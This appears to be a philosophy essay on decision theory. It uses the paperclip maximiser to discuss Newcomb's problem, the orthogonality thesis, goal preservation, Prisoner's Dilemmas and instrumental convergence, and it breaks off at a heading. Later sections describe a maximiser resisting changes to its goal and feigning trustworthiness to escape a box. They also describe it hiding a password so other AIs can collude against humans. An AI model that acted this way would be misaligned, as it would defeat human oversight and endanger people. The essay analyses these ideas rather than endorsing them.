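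As in Newcomb's problem, the result depends on ruling out unpredictable coin tosses. A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin the seller couldn't predict would find $3 at least half the time and make a profit. Without such a coin, a causal theorist can still say that buying one of the boxes would have been profitable, since at least one was full, and that the buyer made the best choice given her beliefs about the contents. But she knew beforehand that whichever box she picked would probably be empty, and she could have walked away without gaining or losing anything, whatever the seller had predicted.

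That last feature is missing from Newcomb's problem, where the value of each act depends on the forecast. One-boxing wins if we compare policies before the predictor has examined anyone, and causal theorists agree that they would bind themselves to it at that stage. But if we compare acts while holding the contents of the box fixed, two-boxing earns $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor is. We can use the predictor to rank theories of rational choice only if we already agree on which comparison measures success, and its payments give us no reason to prefer either.

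## The paperclip maximiser as an agent with one final goal

In Newcomb's problem it takes several stipulations to make money the decider's only motive. The paperclip maximiser has a single motive by definition. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* describes it as an agent that always chooses the act it believes will lead to the greatest number of paperclips. In the entry's more detailed version, its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If N(o) is this total in outcome o, the value of an act is:

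EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × N(o)

This is the formula from the umbrella example, with a count in place of the walker's utilities. Suppose the maximiser can make either 500 paperclips that last a year each or 10 that last a century each. It makes the 10, because they provide 1,000 paperclip-years instead of 500. It also has no aversion to risk. If it can have 1,000 paperclips for certain or a 1 per cent chance of 200,000 equally durable ones, it takes the gamble, since the expected number is 2,000. Many people offered the same choice in dollars would take the certain $1,000.

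Arbital's entry allows the maximiser to have limited computing power, so it may never think of the best act. When it has evaluated the consequences of two acts, it only has to prefer the one it expects to lead to more paperclips. The definition also leaves open which probabilities the maximiser should use, so its goal alone doesn't settle which acts are rational. If Newcomb's predictor filled its boxes with paperclips, a maximiser that followed EDT would take one box and one that followed CDT would take both.

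### Motives the definition removes

Someone who makes paperclips for a living also wants to enjoy the work, have some variety, avoid hurting the neighbours and get home in time for dinner. The maximiser's only final goal is to have more paperclips, and it values these other things only as means to that goal. It would refuse a drug that gave it all the satisfaction of making paperclips while it made none, because taking the drug would leave fewer paperclips in the world. Boredom never affects its choices, since the billionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first. It has no sympathy, so it would spare a person only if doing so led to more paperclips.

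The definition allows the maximiser to have feelings, as long as they make no difference to what it prefers.

The maximiser would also feel no malice toward a person it took apart for raw materials. Aaronson similarly objects to calling it a psychopath, because the word suggests a departure from the human norm, and human norms never applied to the maximiser.

According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, the thought experiment's inventors chose paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. An agent that wanted only to eliminate cancer could do so by killing every human, but readers who share the goal might assume that it also cares about the patients. Few readers care about paperclips for their own sake, so they are less likely to credit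 the agent with good intentions or to approve of its reasoning because they approve of its goal.

### Origin and the dispute over squiggles

The earliest known mention of the example is in a message that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. He mentioned "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in passing, and did not present it as a new idea. Yudkowsky believes he used the example earlier, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the earlier message.

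The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the first developed account of the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July, more than four months after Yudkowsky's message, but he must have written it some time before then, so the dates don't show who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky (2015) gave the precise definition much later, in the first version of the encyclopedia entry.

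The paperclip maximiser has been used to illustrate two different failures of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. In an outer alignment failure, the designers give the system the wrong goal, while in an inner alignment failure, the system's internal processes settle on a goal other than the one it was given. Many readers took the paperclip maximiser to be a machine whose owners had told it to make paperclips, which is an outer failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner failure, in which the system ends up with a goal that looks random to us and that tiny molecules shaped like paperclips happen to satisfy most efficiently. Editors of the LessWrong wiki therefore renamed their page after "squiggles".

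The popular reading fits Bostrom, who wrote of well-meaning programmers making "a big mistake in designing its goal system". It is harder to judge whether it fits Yudkowsky, because the message of March 2003 is too brief to support either lesson. How the agent got its goal makes no difference to the study of rational choice. If anything, squiggles would suit that purpose slightly better, since paperclips have a use.

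### A warning and a model

Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice, once for each of the two main uses of the example. When discussing motives, he argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have a completely arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Later, when discussing risks, he imagines programmers accidentally creating such a machine, which converts first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

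The warning depends on several claims about technology, including that people could build a superintelligence, that they might give it the wrong goal, and that it would become too powerful to stop. Someone can reject any of these claims without rejecting the idea of an agent that wants only paperclips. As a model of means-end reasoning, the maximiser needs only a coherent set of preferences and great skill in satisfying them. The fact that nobody would want to build one doesn't count against the model, just as the fact that nobody has built Neal's facility doesn't count against Newcomb's problem. But the model alone can't support the warning, since a clear description of an agent is not evidence that one will exist.

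### Older figures with strange ends

Philosophers had imagined people with peculiar ends long before 2003. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger is an early example. Later writers described such people in more detail but disagreed about what the examples proved.

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) holds that what is good for a person depends on the plan of life that it would be rational for that person to follow. He considers an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls would first look for some other explanation, such as a neurosis. But if the man enjoys nothing else and cannot change, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. The case is awkward because Rawls also believes in what he calls the Aristotelian Principle,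 that people tend to find activities dull if they don't make interesting use of their abilities. He uses the grass counter to show that his definition of a person's good would hold even if this generalisation had exceptions.

Derek Parfit used an example of a strange goal to argue for the opposite conclusion, that some preferences are irrational in themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a hedonist who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on future Tuesdays. The hedonist would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, although when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this man was irrational even though he had no false beliefs about Tuesdays or pain.

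Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where she called people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". She used them to argue that what matters is contingent on what an agent happens to value. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post, sets out part of her argument and disputes it. Street thinks that Parfit's man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. If his preferences change at midnight, he works against himself, arranging a painful operation on Monday and trying to cancel it on Tuesday. She therefore describes a more consistent character, Indy, who remains indifferent to the pain when Tuesday comes. Indy is like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals, except that Indy's detachment comes and goes each week.

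The post objects that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so he may be avoiding suffering like everyone else. It proposes a test in which a machine that can produce any experience offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, while he is made to believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. This shows that Indy is a poor substitute for the original character. The objection is weaker against Street's broader claim, because her supporters can accept that a man who chose Tuesday would be coherent and deny that he was making a mistake.

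Parfit's example is also persuasive partly because the pain is the hedonist's own. He cares about his suffering on the other six days, so the exception for Tuesdays looks arbitrary even from his point of view. The maximiser's desire for paperclips is not an exception to anything else it cares about. Anyone who considers the maximiser irrational must therefore say that an end can be irrational even when it fits with everything else the agent wants.

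Warren Quinn's 1993 example is closer to this. Quinn imagines being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. He holds that this state may explain why he turns on a radio but gives him no reason to do it. According to *Good Things* in the London Review of Books, Quinn was arguing against the view that desires can be reasons in themselves. He argued that only judgements of value can be, because a reason has to justify an act and a desire can only cause it.

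Rawls and Street accepted their eccentrics as rational, or at least as free of error, whereas Parfit and Quinn used theirs to object to a purely instrumental view of rationality. The maximiser has less in common with ordinary people than any of these characters. The grass counter enjoys counting, and the man with the radios has other desires that can hold him back.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the possibility of a paperclip maximiser into the orthogonality thesis, which states that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, or skill at predicting, planning and choosing how to reach a goal. The thesis has minor exceptions, since a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an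 urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

Hume's view of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis. If beliefs can't motivate action without a desire, learning more about the world can't by itself give an agent new goals. But Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

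One common argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is so large that it should contain minds with almost any goal. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, a LessWrong post, describes human minds as a small part of this space, which also includes AI systems unlike anything human. But the argument applies equally well to any other property a mind might have, so it reveals little about goals in particular.

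Yudkowsky gives a better argument in *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for plans that produce more. We would also keep ourselves fed and do any scientific research that seemed likely to help. None of these calculations depends on why we want the paperclips, so an agent that wanted them for their own sake could do the same calculations and reach the same plans.

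This argument applies to goals that someone could work out how to achieve. It excludes contradictory goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, because no amount of money would help us achieve them.

Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, according to which an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, from a strong form, according to which it needs no special defect or complication. The strong form would be false if, for example, the maximiser had to be bad at thinking about itself in order not to notice that paperclips are pointless. It would then be less capable than a person working for the aliens' reward. Critics have pointed out that some defenders go further still. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses them of sliding from the claim that such agents could exist to the suggestion that intelligence reveals almost nothing about which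 goals an agent will have. The three claims need different evidence:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible | Proof that intelligence at that level rules out the goal |
| It needs no defect that a paid paperclip maker lacks | Evidence that wanting paperclips for themselves makes an agent less capable |
| Intelligent agents are about as likely to have one goal as another | Evidence that the ways such agents come about favour some goals |

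Using the maximiser as a model of instrumental rationality requires the first two claims but not the third. Some people accept only a weaker claim than any of these. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the case for AI risk he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and assumed that the rest of the orthogonality thesis meant roughly the same. The thesis is stronger than that, since a person could agree that some AIs would be unkind and still doubt that a highly intelligent one could want only paperclips.

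The argument from payment is weakest where it moves from people to the maximiser. A person who makes paperclips for money has other ends, which the money serves, and remains the kind of mind we know can function. It doesn't automatically follow that a mind with no other ends would also function. Yudkowsky's further evidence comes from mathematical descriptions of ideal agents. If computing power is unlimited, one can write down a procedure that evaluates every available act by its expected number of paperclips and chooses the best. Replacing paperclips with happy people changes only what the procedure counts. More realistic agents would have to use shortcuts, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why shortcuts should exist for maximising happiness but not for maximising paperclips. This doesn't quite prove the strong form, but it shifts the burden of proof to its critics.

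### Whether a rational agent would revise the goal

Before the first known use of the paperclip example, Yudkowsky (1999) himself wrote that people with enough superintelligence would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas they started with. Many readers of the example similarly think that an agent clever enough to take apart a planet would surely notice that paperclips are not worth the trouble.

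*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends this thought with an analogy. We can imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it thinks is false, and some intelligent people do reject evolution. But we should still expect a very intelligent AI to accept it, because it can reason well in general. Similarly, the essay argues that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, but this doesn't settle whether an agent 100,000 times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would conclude that some things "just aren't worth doing".

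The usual reply is that the maximiser would judge a change of goal by the goal it already has. Suppose it expects a billion paperclips to exist if it keeps its goal, and a million if it alters itself to care about human welfare instead. It would keep its goal, because that leads to more paperclips. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he foresees that more people would die if he took it. We admire Gandhi's refusal, and his reasoning has the same structure as the maximiser's.

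An agent of this kind might still change its final goal for the sake of paperclips. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its promises. It might do better to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others verify the change. The agent would make this change as a means to its old goal, without concluding that the old goal was foolish.

This reply shows that the maximiser would not choose to abandon its goal. But the objection was that it would see that the goal was worthless, and people don't normally choose what they see. The analogy with evolution fails because an agent can place no value on human life without making any false predictions. It can know exactly how people will suffer and what they will say about it. An agent that denies evolution, however, will make false predictions about bacteria and fossils, and some of those errors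 could leave it with fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that the maximiser can choose using only facts about how many paperclips each act would produce, and that it never has to ask whether paperclips are good.

A critic can answer that the worthlessness of paperclips is also a fact, and that anyone who fully understood it would be moved by it. Yudkowsky calls this position universalist moral internalism, and agrees that it contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if the position is true, because if understanding moral facts requires a special faculty, an agent might lack it and still be superb at planning. The critic could then say that such an agent is not fully rational, or not truly intelligent, but Yudkowsky replies that no definition of these words would make it less able to achieve its goal. To defeat the strong form of the thesis, the critic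 would have to show that planning requires the same faculty, which nobody has done.

Human experience is a poor guide here because people do revise foolish goals. A woman who had collected paperclips for twenty years might decide she had wasted her time, but she would be judging the collection by other things she cares about, such as her friends or her curiosity. The maximiser has no other desires by which to judge its goal. Bostrom notes that people have many competing desires and may have no top goal, so his argument that agents will preserve their top goals need not apply to people.

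### Whether a bare disposition gives a reason

Quinn's example raises a different difficulty. The maximiser may be very good at making paperclips and always want to make them, yet have no reason to make any. If so, it is odd to treat it as a model of rationality.

Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, argue for Quinn's verdict. They stipulate that the man with the radios acts intentionally. For example, he will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks they are wired to explosives. However, he feels no attraction to turning them on. Suppose he stops to ask himself why he does it. He doesn't enjoy it, it benefits nobody, and the fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. The reasonable conclusion is that he has no reason to do it. They add the principle that someone has a reason to do something only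 if it is rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one. It follows that the man has no reason to turn on radios.

They conclude that desires provide reasons only because they dispose us to have feelings such as attraction or aversion. On this view, a maximiser without feelings would have no reason to make paperclips. It would behave as if it desired them, but would not desire them in the ordinary sense. A maximiser that felt attracted to paperclips would have at least some reason to make them. The usual definition of the maximiser doesn't specify whether it has such feelings, so it leaves open whether the maximiser has any reason to make paperclips.

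Philosophers who derive all reasons from desires can reject Quinn's verdict. Parfit (2001) calls their theories desire-based. Finlay, in *Responding to Normativity*, defends the view that reasons depend on desires, and notes that it is natural to answer "Why should I?" with "Because I want to". He admits that the view faces serious difficulties, which most philosophers who have thought about them believe cannot be overcome.

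Another response doesn't require taking sides. If the man with the radios intends to turn one on but does not intend to take the step he believes necessary, he is incoherent, even if he has no reason to want the radio on. The shopper who does not intend to get on her bike is incoherent in the same way, and so would be a maximiser that knew how to double its output and chose not to. We can therefore assess how well a maximiser pursues its goal while agreeing with Quinn that there is no reason to pursue that goal. Bostrom avoids the dispute similarly by making his thesis about intelligence instead of rationality, because some philosophers use "rationality" to mean more than skill in choosing means.

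This response means that a philosopher who believes no end is more reasonable than any other can't cite the maximiser as evidence, because its inventors stipulated its goal without arguing that the goal was reasonable. Yudkowsky similarly denies that the orthogonality thesis implies moral relativism, since watching the maximiser could teach us which acts lead to more paperclips, but not whether making paperclips is as well justified as doing good.

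## The paperclip maximiser as the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma between a paperclip maximiser, which wants only paperclips, and someone who thinks paperclips are worthless. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, both do worse than if neither had.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the prisoner story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In one version, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each faces a year in prison. A suspect who testifies against the other takes a year off her own sentence and adds two years to his.

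| | He stays silent | He testifies |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 1 year each | 3 years for her, 0 for him |
| She testifies | 0 years for her, 3 for him | 2 years each |

Staying silent counts as cooperating and testifying as defecting. A suspect who cares only about her own sentence ranks the outcomes from best to worst as follows: she defects while her partner cooperates, both cooperate, both defect, and she cooperates while he defects. Defection dominates because it shortens her sentence by a year whatever he does. If he reasons the same way, they each serve two years, when they could have served one by both staying silent.

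A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, then for both to cooperate, then for both to defect, and least prefers to cooperate while the other defects. The players need not be selfish, and nobody has to compare what one gains with what the other loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would like both caps best. Each does better by keeping a cap than by handing it over, whatever the other does, but both would rather swap than keep what they have.

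### Readers who care about the other prisoner

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the usual story "fake" because readers have to pretend they don't care about the other prisoner. He compares this to asking jurors to pretend they don't know how events turned out. People have a sense of fairness, honour and sympathy, which he attributes to ancestors who faced the same partners repeatedly. They can't switch it off for a textbook exercise, so the idea of a partner serving three years because of them still bothers them.

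One way sympathy can change the game is by removing the dilemma. Staying silent adds one year to the suspect's sentence and takes two years off her partner's. If she minds a year of his sentence more than half as much as a year of her own, she should stay silent whatever he does. The forum post *three reasons to cooperate* derives the same threshold for a game in which each player can accept a 1 per cent risk of death to spare the other a 2 per cent risk.

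Other people would hate to betray a partner who stayed silent but would feel no guilt about testifying against one who betrayed them. They most want both to cooperate, so they are playing what game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each should hunt the stag if the other will, so they need to trust each other. Yudkowsky thinks many people approach the prisoners' story this way, looking for a way to ensure that both cooperate rather than a way to defect against a partner who cooperates.

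Game theorists can answer that the payoffs in the table are supposed to reflect everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player. This defends the formal game but not the prison story used to illustrate it. If readers see years in prison and respond partly out of loyalty, their feeling that cooperation is sensible may be correct for the game they imagine but irrelevant to the one in the table.

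### Lives and paperclips

Yudkowsky therefore replaces the partner with an agent for which readers have no sympathy. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. Humanity can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use S to make paperclips. Just before the connection between the two worlds collapses, each side has one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance. Seizing the extra share counts as defecting, and the results are as follows.

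| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

If the maximiser cooperates, humanity can save three billion people by defecting or two billion by cooperating. If the maximiser defects, humanity can save one billion by defecting or none by cooperating. Defecting therefore saves an extra billion either way. The maximiser likewise gains a paperclip by defecting, getting three instead of two if humanity cooperates and one instead of none if humanity defects. Both players therefore have the order of preference that a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. Both also prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, which saves a billion fewer people and produces one fewer paperclip. Subtracting each prison term in the prison story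 from three years gives the same four payoffs.

Yudkowsky's setup removes several ordinary reasons to cooperate. He stipulates that the maximiser feels neither pleasure nor pain, so it won't suffer if humanity betrays it. It also has no sense of fairness that humanity could appeal to or offend. The two sides have never interacted before and never will again, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Humanity can't offer to make paperclips on Earth or threaten to destroy them either, because the maximiser values only the paperclips in its own universe.

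However, the new story also biases readers. Yudkowsky says he chose the payoffs to make readers indignant that anyone would trade billions of lives for a couple of paperclips. Sympathy made readers reluctant to defect in the old story, but here it gives them a strong motive to defect. The payoff table would have the same structure if the maximiser stood to gain two trillion paperclips instead of two, but its demand for a share might seem less outrageous.

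The human player is also no longer selfish. She acts for four billion patients, and Yudkowsky remarks that defecting against a cooperator seems "righter" to her than mutual cooperation. This shows that a Prisoner's Dilemma can arise between a moral agent and one with no morals. If each paperclip were instead a billion human lives that she valued equally, mutual cooperation would save four billion people in total, one-sided defection three billion and mutual defection two billion. She would then cooperate whatever the other side did, so there would be no dilemma. The dilemma therefore depends on the players having different ends. Two paperclip maximisers that both valued every paperclip in existence would not face it either.

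In a postscript, Yudkowsky says that rational agents should sometimes cooperate in a single round, when the other player will cooperate if it expects them to do the same. He doesn't conclude that humanity should defect, but before readers consider the argument for mutual cooperation, he wants them to stop thinking of it as good in itself.

### A fellow prisoner as a predictor

The argument Yudkowsky has in mind is closely related to the one for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Lewis argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000.

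| | You leave the thousand | You take the thousand |
|---|---|---|
| I leave the thousand | $1,000,000 each | $0 for me, $1,001,000 for you |
| I take the thousand | $1,001,000 for me, $0 for you | $1,000 each |

My winnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma are the same as in Newcomb's problem. In both, I can have the thousand if I want it, and nothing I do affects whether I get the million. The remaining difference is that your choice decides whether I get the million in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while a predictor's forecast of my choice decides it in Newcomb's problem.

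Lewis removes this difference in steps. Nobody has to predict my choice, because a machine could pay out according to the result of some process that would have been good evidence for a prediction. One such process is to put a replica of me in the same situation and see what it does. The replica might be a flesh-and-blood copy, a scale model or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and it need not be very accurate. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as my fellow prisoner. Lewis concludes that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

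The threshold formula for Newcomb's problem therefore applies to Yudkowsky's table. The maximiser's cooperation is worth two billion lives to humanity, which takes the place of the million, and defecting is worth an extra billion, which takes the place of the thousand. Let R be the probability that the maximiser makes the same choice as humanity, whichever that is, and let value be proportional to lives saved. EDT recommends cooperating when:

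R > 1/2 + (1 billion)/(2 × 2 billion) = 0.75

If R is 0.9, cooperating saves 1.8 billion people on average and defecting saves 1.2 billion. CDT recommends defecting whatever R is. Lewis's version has the usual prizes, which give a threshold of 0.5005, so the maximiser would have to resemble humanity much more closely than his prisoners have to resemble each other.

Lewis would take the thousand, however alike the prisoners were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. Leslie thinks Lewis fails to appreciate the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double throws a stone whenever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it is as good as true causation for getting things done. A causal theorist would say that the double was going to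 throw the stone anyway.

Lewis's comparison requires more than matching choices. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem*, discusses an objection from the philosopher J. Howard Sobel. Suppose a player is nearly certain that she will defect, and nearly certain on independent grounds that the other player will too. She expects their choices to match, but if she cooperated, he would probably still defect. She learns nothing about his choice from her own, so she is in much the same position as the student who had worked out Cassandra's forecast. Badici accepts the example but denies that it refutes Lewis, because a replica must reason as she does, not merely reach the same decision. A human who expects a paperclip maximiser to defect because it is ruthless, and expects humanity to defect because it is indignant, has no replica in this sense.

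Bermúdez objects that very similar players can't take the mismatched outcomes seriously. If a player is sure that the other will do as she does, two of the four outcomes are practically impossible, and she no longer believes she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici replies that Lewis never required such confidence. This seems right, since even at the higher threshold of 0.75, the players may choose differently one time in four.

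### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried the argument on real people by sending a letter to twenty friends. He described the results in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend had to answer "C" for cooperate or "D" for defect, without consulting anyone, and that answer was their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator earned nothing. Everyone would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told them to aim only to get as much money as possible for themselves.

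Hofstadter hoped that everyone would cooperate. He reasoned that if logic determines an answer, it determines the same answer for everybody, just as children in different states will all find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Each player should therefore expect the others to reach the same conclusion, and should prefer the world in which everybody cooperates. He called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so. He insisted that no player's choice influences another's. A child who corrects an answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change what the other children wrote, but should now expect them to have written 39.

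Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated. Each defector received $43, made up of $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors. Each cooperator received $15.

The players' reasons support Yudkowsky's complaint that people can't simply set their sympathies and scruples aside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Charles Brenner cooperated because he didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Martin Gardner defected with regret, saying he would defect for money and cooperate for satisfaction. Hofstadter complained that people were cooperating for the wrong reasons and wished he had told them to disregard morality and guilt. Yudkowsky would presumably expect that instruction to fail too. Hofstadter's twenty friends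 are a small and unusual sample, but they were intelligent and had clear instructions, and some still cared about more than the money.

The result is less damaging to Hofstadter's argument, which concerns ideal reasoners. That argument's weakness is its comparison with arithmetic. The answer to a sum doesn't depend on which answer would make everyone happier. Similarly, if there is one rational choice, all perfectly rational players will make it, but it might be to defect. Causal theorists think it is, and would expect such players to end up with $19 each. The comparison of $57 with $19 settles the matter only if a player should choose as if choosing for everyone who reasons alike, as FDT recommends and CDT denies. Schmidt-Petri similarly argues that two players who both aim to maximise their payoffs will behave alike because they face the same situation. This doesn't show which choice they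 will make.

The case of Scott Buresh, one of the defectors, shows how little a player can sometimes learn about the others from his own reasoning. Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much, and defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh should have expected the others to do the same calculation. But Buresh had already used his inclinations to estimate what the others would do, so his final decision may have told him little more about them, just as a smoker who has noticed her craving learns little from lighting a cigarette.

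### Why a maximiser need not reason like a human

Hofstadter's friends shared a language, a culture and in most cases probably an education, and they still disagreed. A paperclip maximiser from another dimension shares none of these with us. If a person cooperates out of fairness or defects out of indignation, her choice is no evidence of what an agent with neither motive will do. A maximiser that follows CDT will defect however carefully humanity reasons about replicas, so cooperating with it will save nobody.

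The maximiser's choice could still depend on humanity's if it could predict humanity. *three reasons to cooperate* distinguishes this kind of prediction from similarity. Two players are similar if a common process produces both decisions, in which case neither has to think about the other. Prediction can also link them, if one models the other and cooperates only if it expects cooperation in return. The post compares this to an ordinary sale, in which a shopkeeper hands over a toaster only because the customer will pay for it.

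Both players have a reason to cooperate only if each can predict the other. Suppose the maximiser can foresee exactly what humanity will do, but humanity can only guess about the maximiser. Humanity's choice then doesn't depend on what the maximiser would do, so the maximiser gets an extra paperclip by defecting. It has a reason to cooperate only if its disposition to cooperate affects what humanity chooses. The post suggests that this would take a far better ability to reason about strangers than our civilisation has. One commenter thought the post too pessimistic, because people often predict accurately which of their friends will cooperate. But people know much more about their friends than they would about a maximiser.

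Computer programs can meet this condition if they can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies the dilemma when players have some information about each other from outside the game. A program can be written to cooperate if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs play each other, each one's choice depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, implies that they will find the proof and cooperate. This holds even if one program's goal is to save lives and the other's is to make paperclips.

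Yudkowsky's story gives humanity no such access to the maximiser's mind. Without it, there is little reason to put the chance of a matching choice above 0.75 for both cooperating and defecting, so even EDT would probably recommend defecting. FDT would recommend it too, unless humanity had reason to think the maximiser's choice depended on humanity's own reasoning, so the case for cooperating has to rest on facts that the payoff table leaves out.

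### Cooperation that excludes humans

Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, argues that agents following a theory like FDT cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. A paperclip maximiser would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would cooperate in any case. Some people have hoped that a maximiser following such a theory would be considerate enough to leave humanity a few stars, but Soares thinks this misunderstands why such agents cooperate.

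Soares thinks that humans dealing with a superintelligent maximiser would be in the position of the rock. He imagines a person who has one locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. She can't understand its mind in detail, but she gives it a 50 per cent chance of keeping the bargain and decides that this is good enough. She would have made the same decision if the maximiser were one that would betray her. Once free, it therefore loses nothing by taking the whole universe, which it can turn into twice as many paperclips as half.

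If the human player released only machines that would keep their word, the maximiser would have an incentive to make its intentions clear, but an even stronger one to seem trustworthy while planning to betray her. Soares suggests that it could hide a password in a part of its mind that only a very advanced intelligence could read, and cooperate only with those who found it. Two maximisers with different goals could then deal honestly with each other and both defect against humans. He adds that people who understood such a mind well enough to check its promises could probably build one that would treat them well without a bargain.

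Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, disagrees with Soares's pessimism, and their debate is largely about how much the maximiser would have to give up. Giving up half the universe would be an enormous loss, but the maximiser would lose very little by sparing one planet or star. It might do this for a small chance that it was in a simulation whose makers would reward it with paperclips for sparing people. Soares answers that one star system, perhaps 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, would still make a great many paperclips, and that a superintelligence could become confident enough to rule out even such remote chances. He also asks why the makers of a simulation would reward kindness to humans instead of something else, such as building giant gold obelisks. The chance of a reward depends on what those makers would want, so the maximiser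 would have to estimate that before deciding whether sparing anyone was worth the lost paperclips.

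## Which means follow from having a goal at all

Soares and Matolcsi disagree about how much a paperclip maximiser would give up, but both assume it would want to control as much matter as possible. It is defined only by its goal of making paperclips, so its interest in matter must come from combining that goal with facts about the world, such as how much steel a paperclip contains (about a gram). An agent that wanted staples would want matter for the same reason. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals call for some of the same means, such as survival and resources.

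To study which means follow from having a goal at all, we have to hold the agent's goal fixed, because something is a means only if it serves an end. The goal also has to be arbitrary. Most people value staying alive for its own sake, so we learn little from their efforts to survive about which means other goals require. Paperclips have no special connection with survival, so if a paperclip maximiser has a reason to survive, an agent that wants staples or digits of pi probably has the same reason.

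### The means a paperclip maximiser needs

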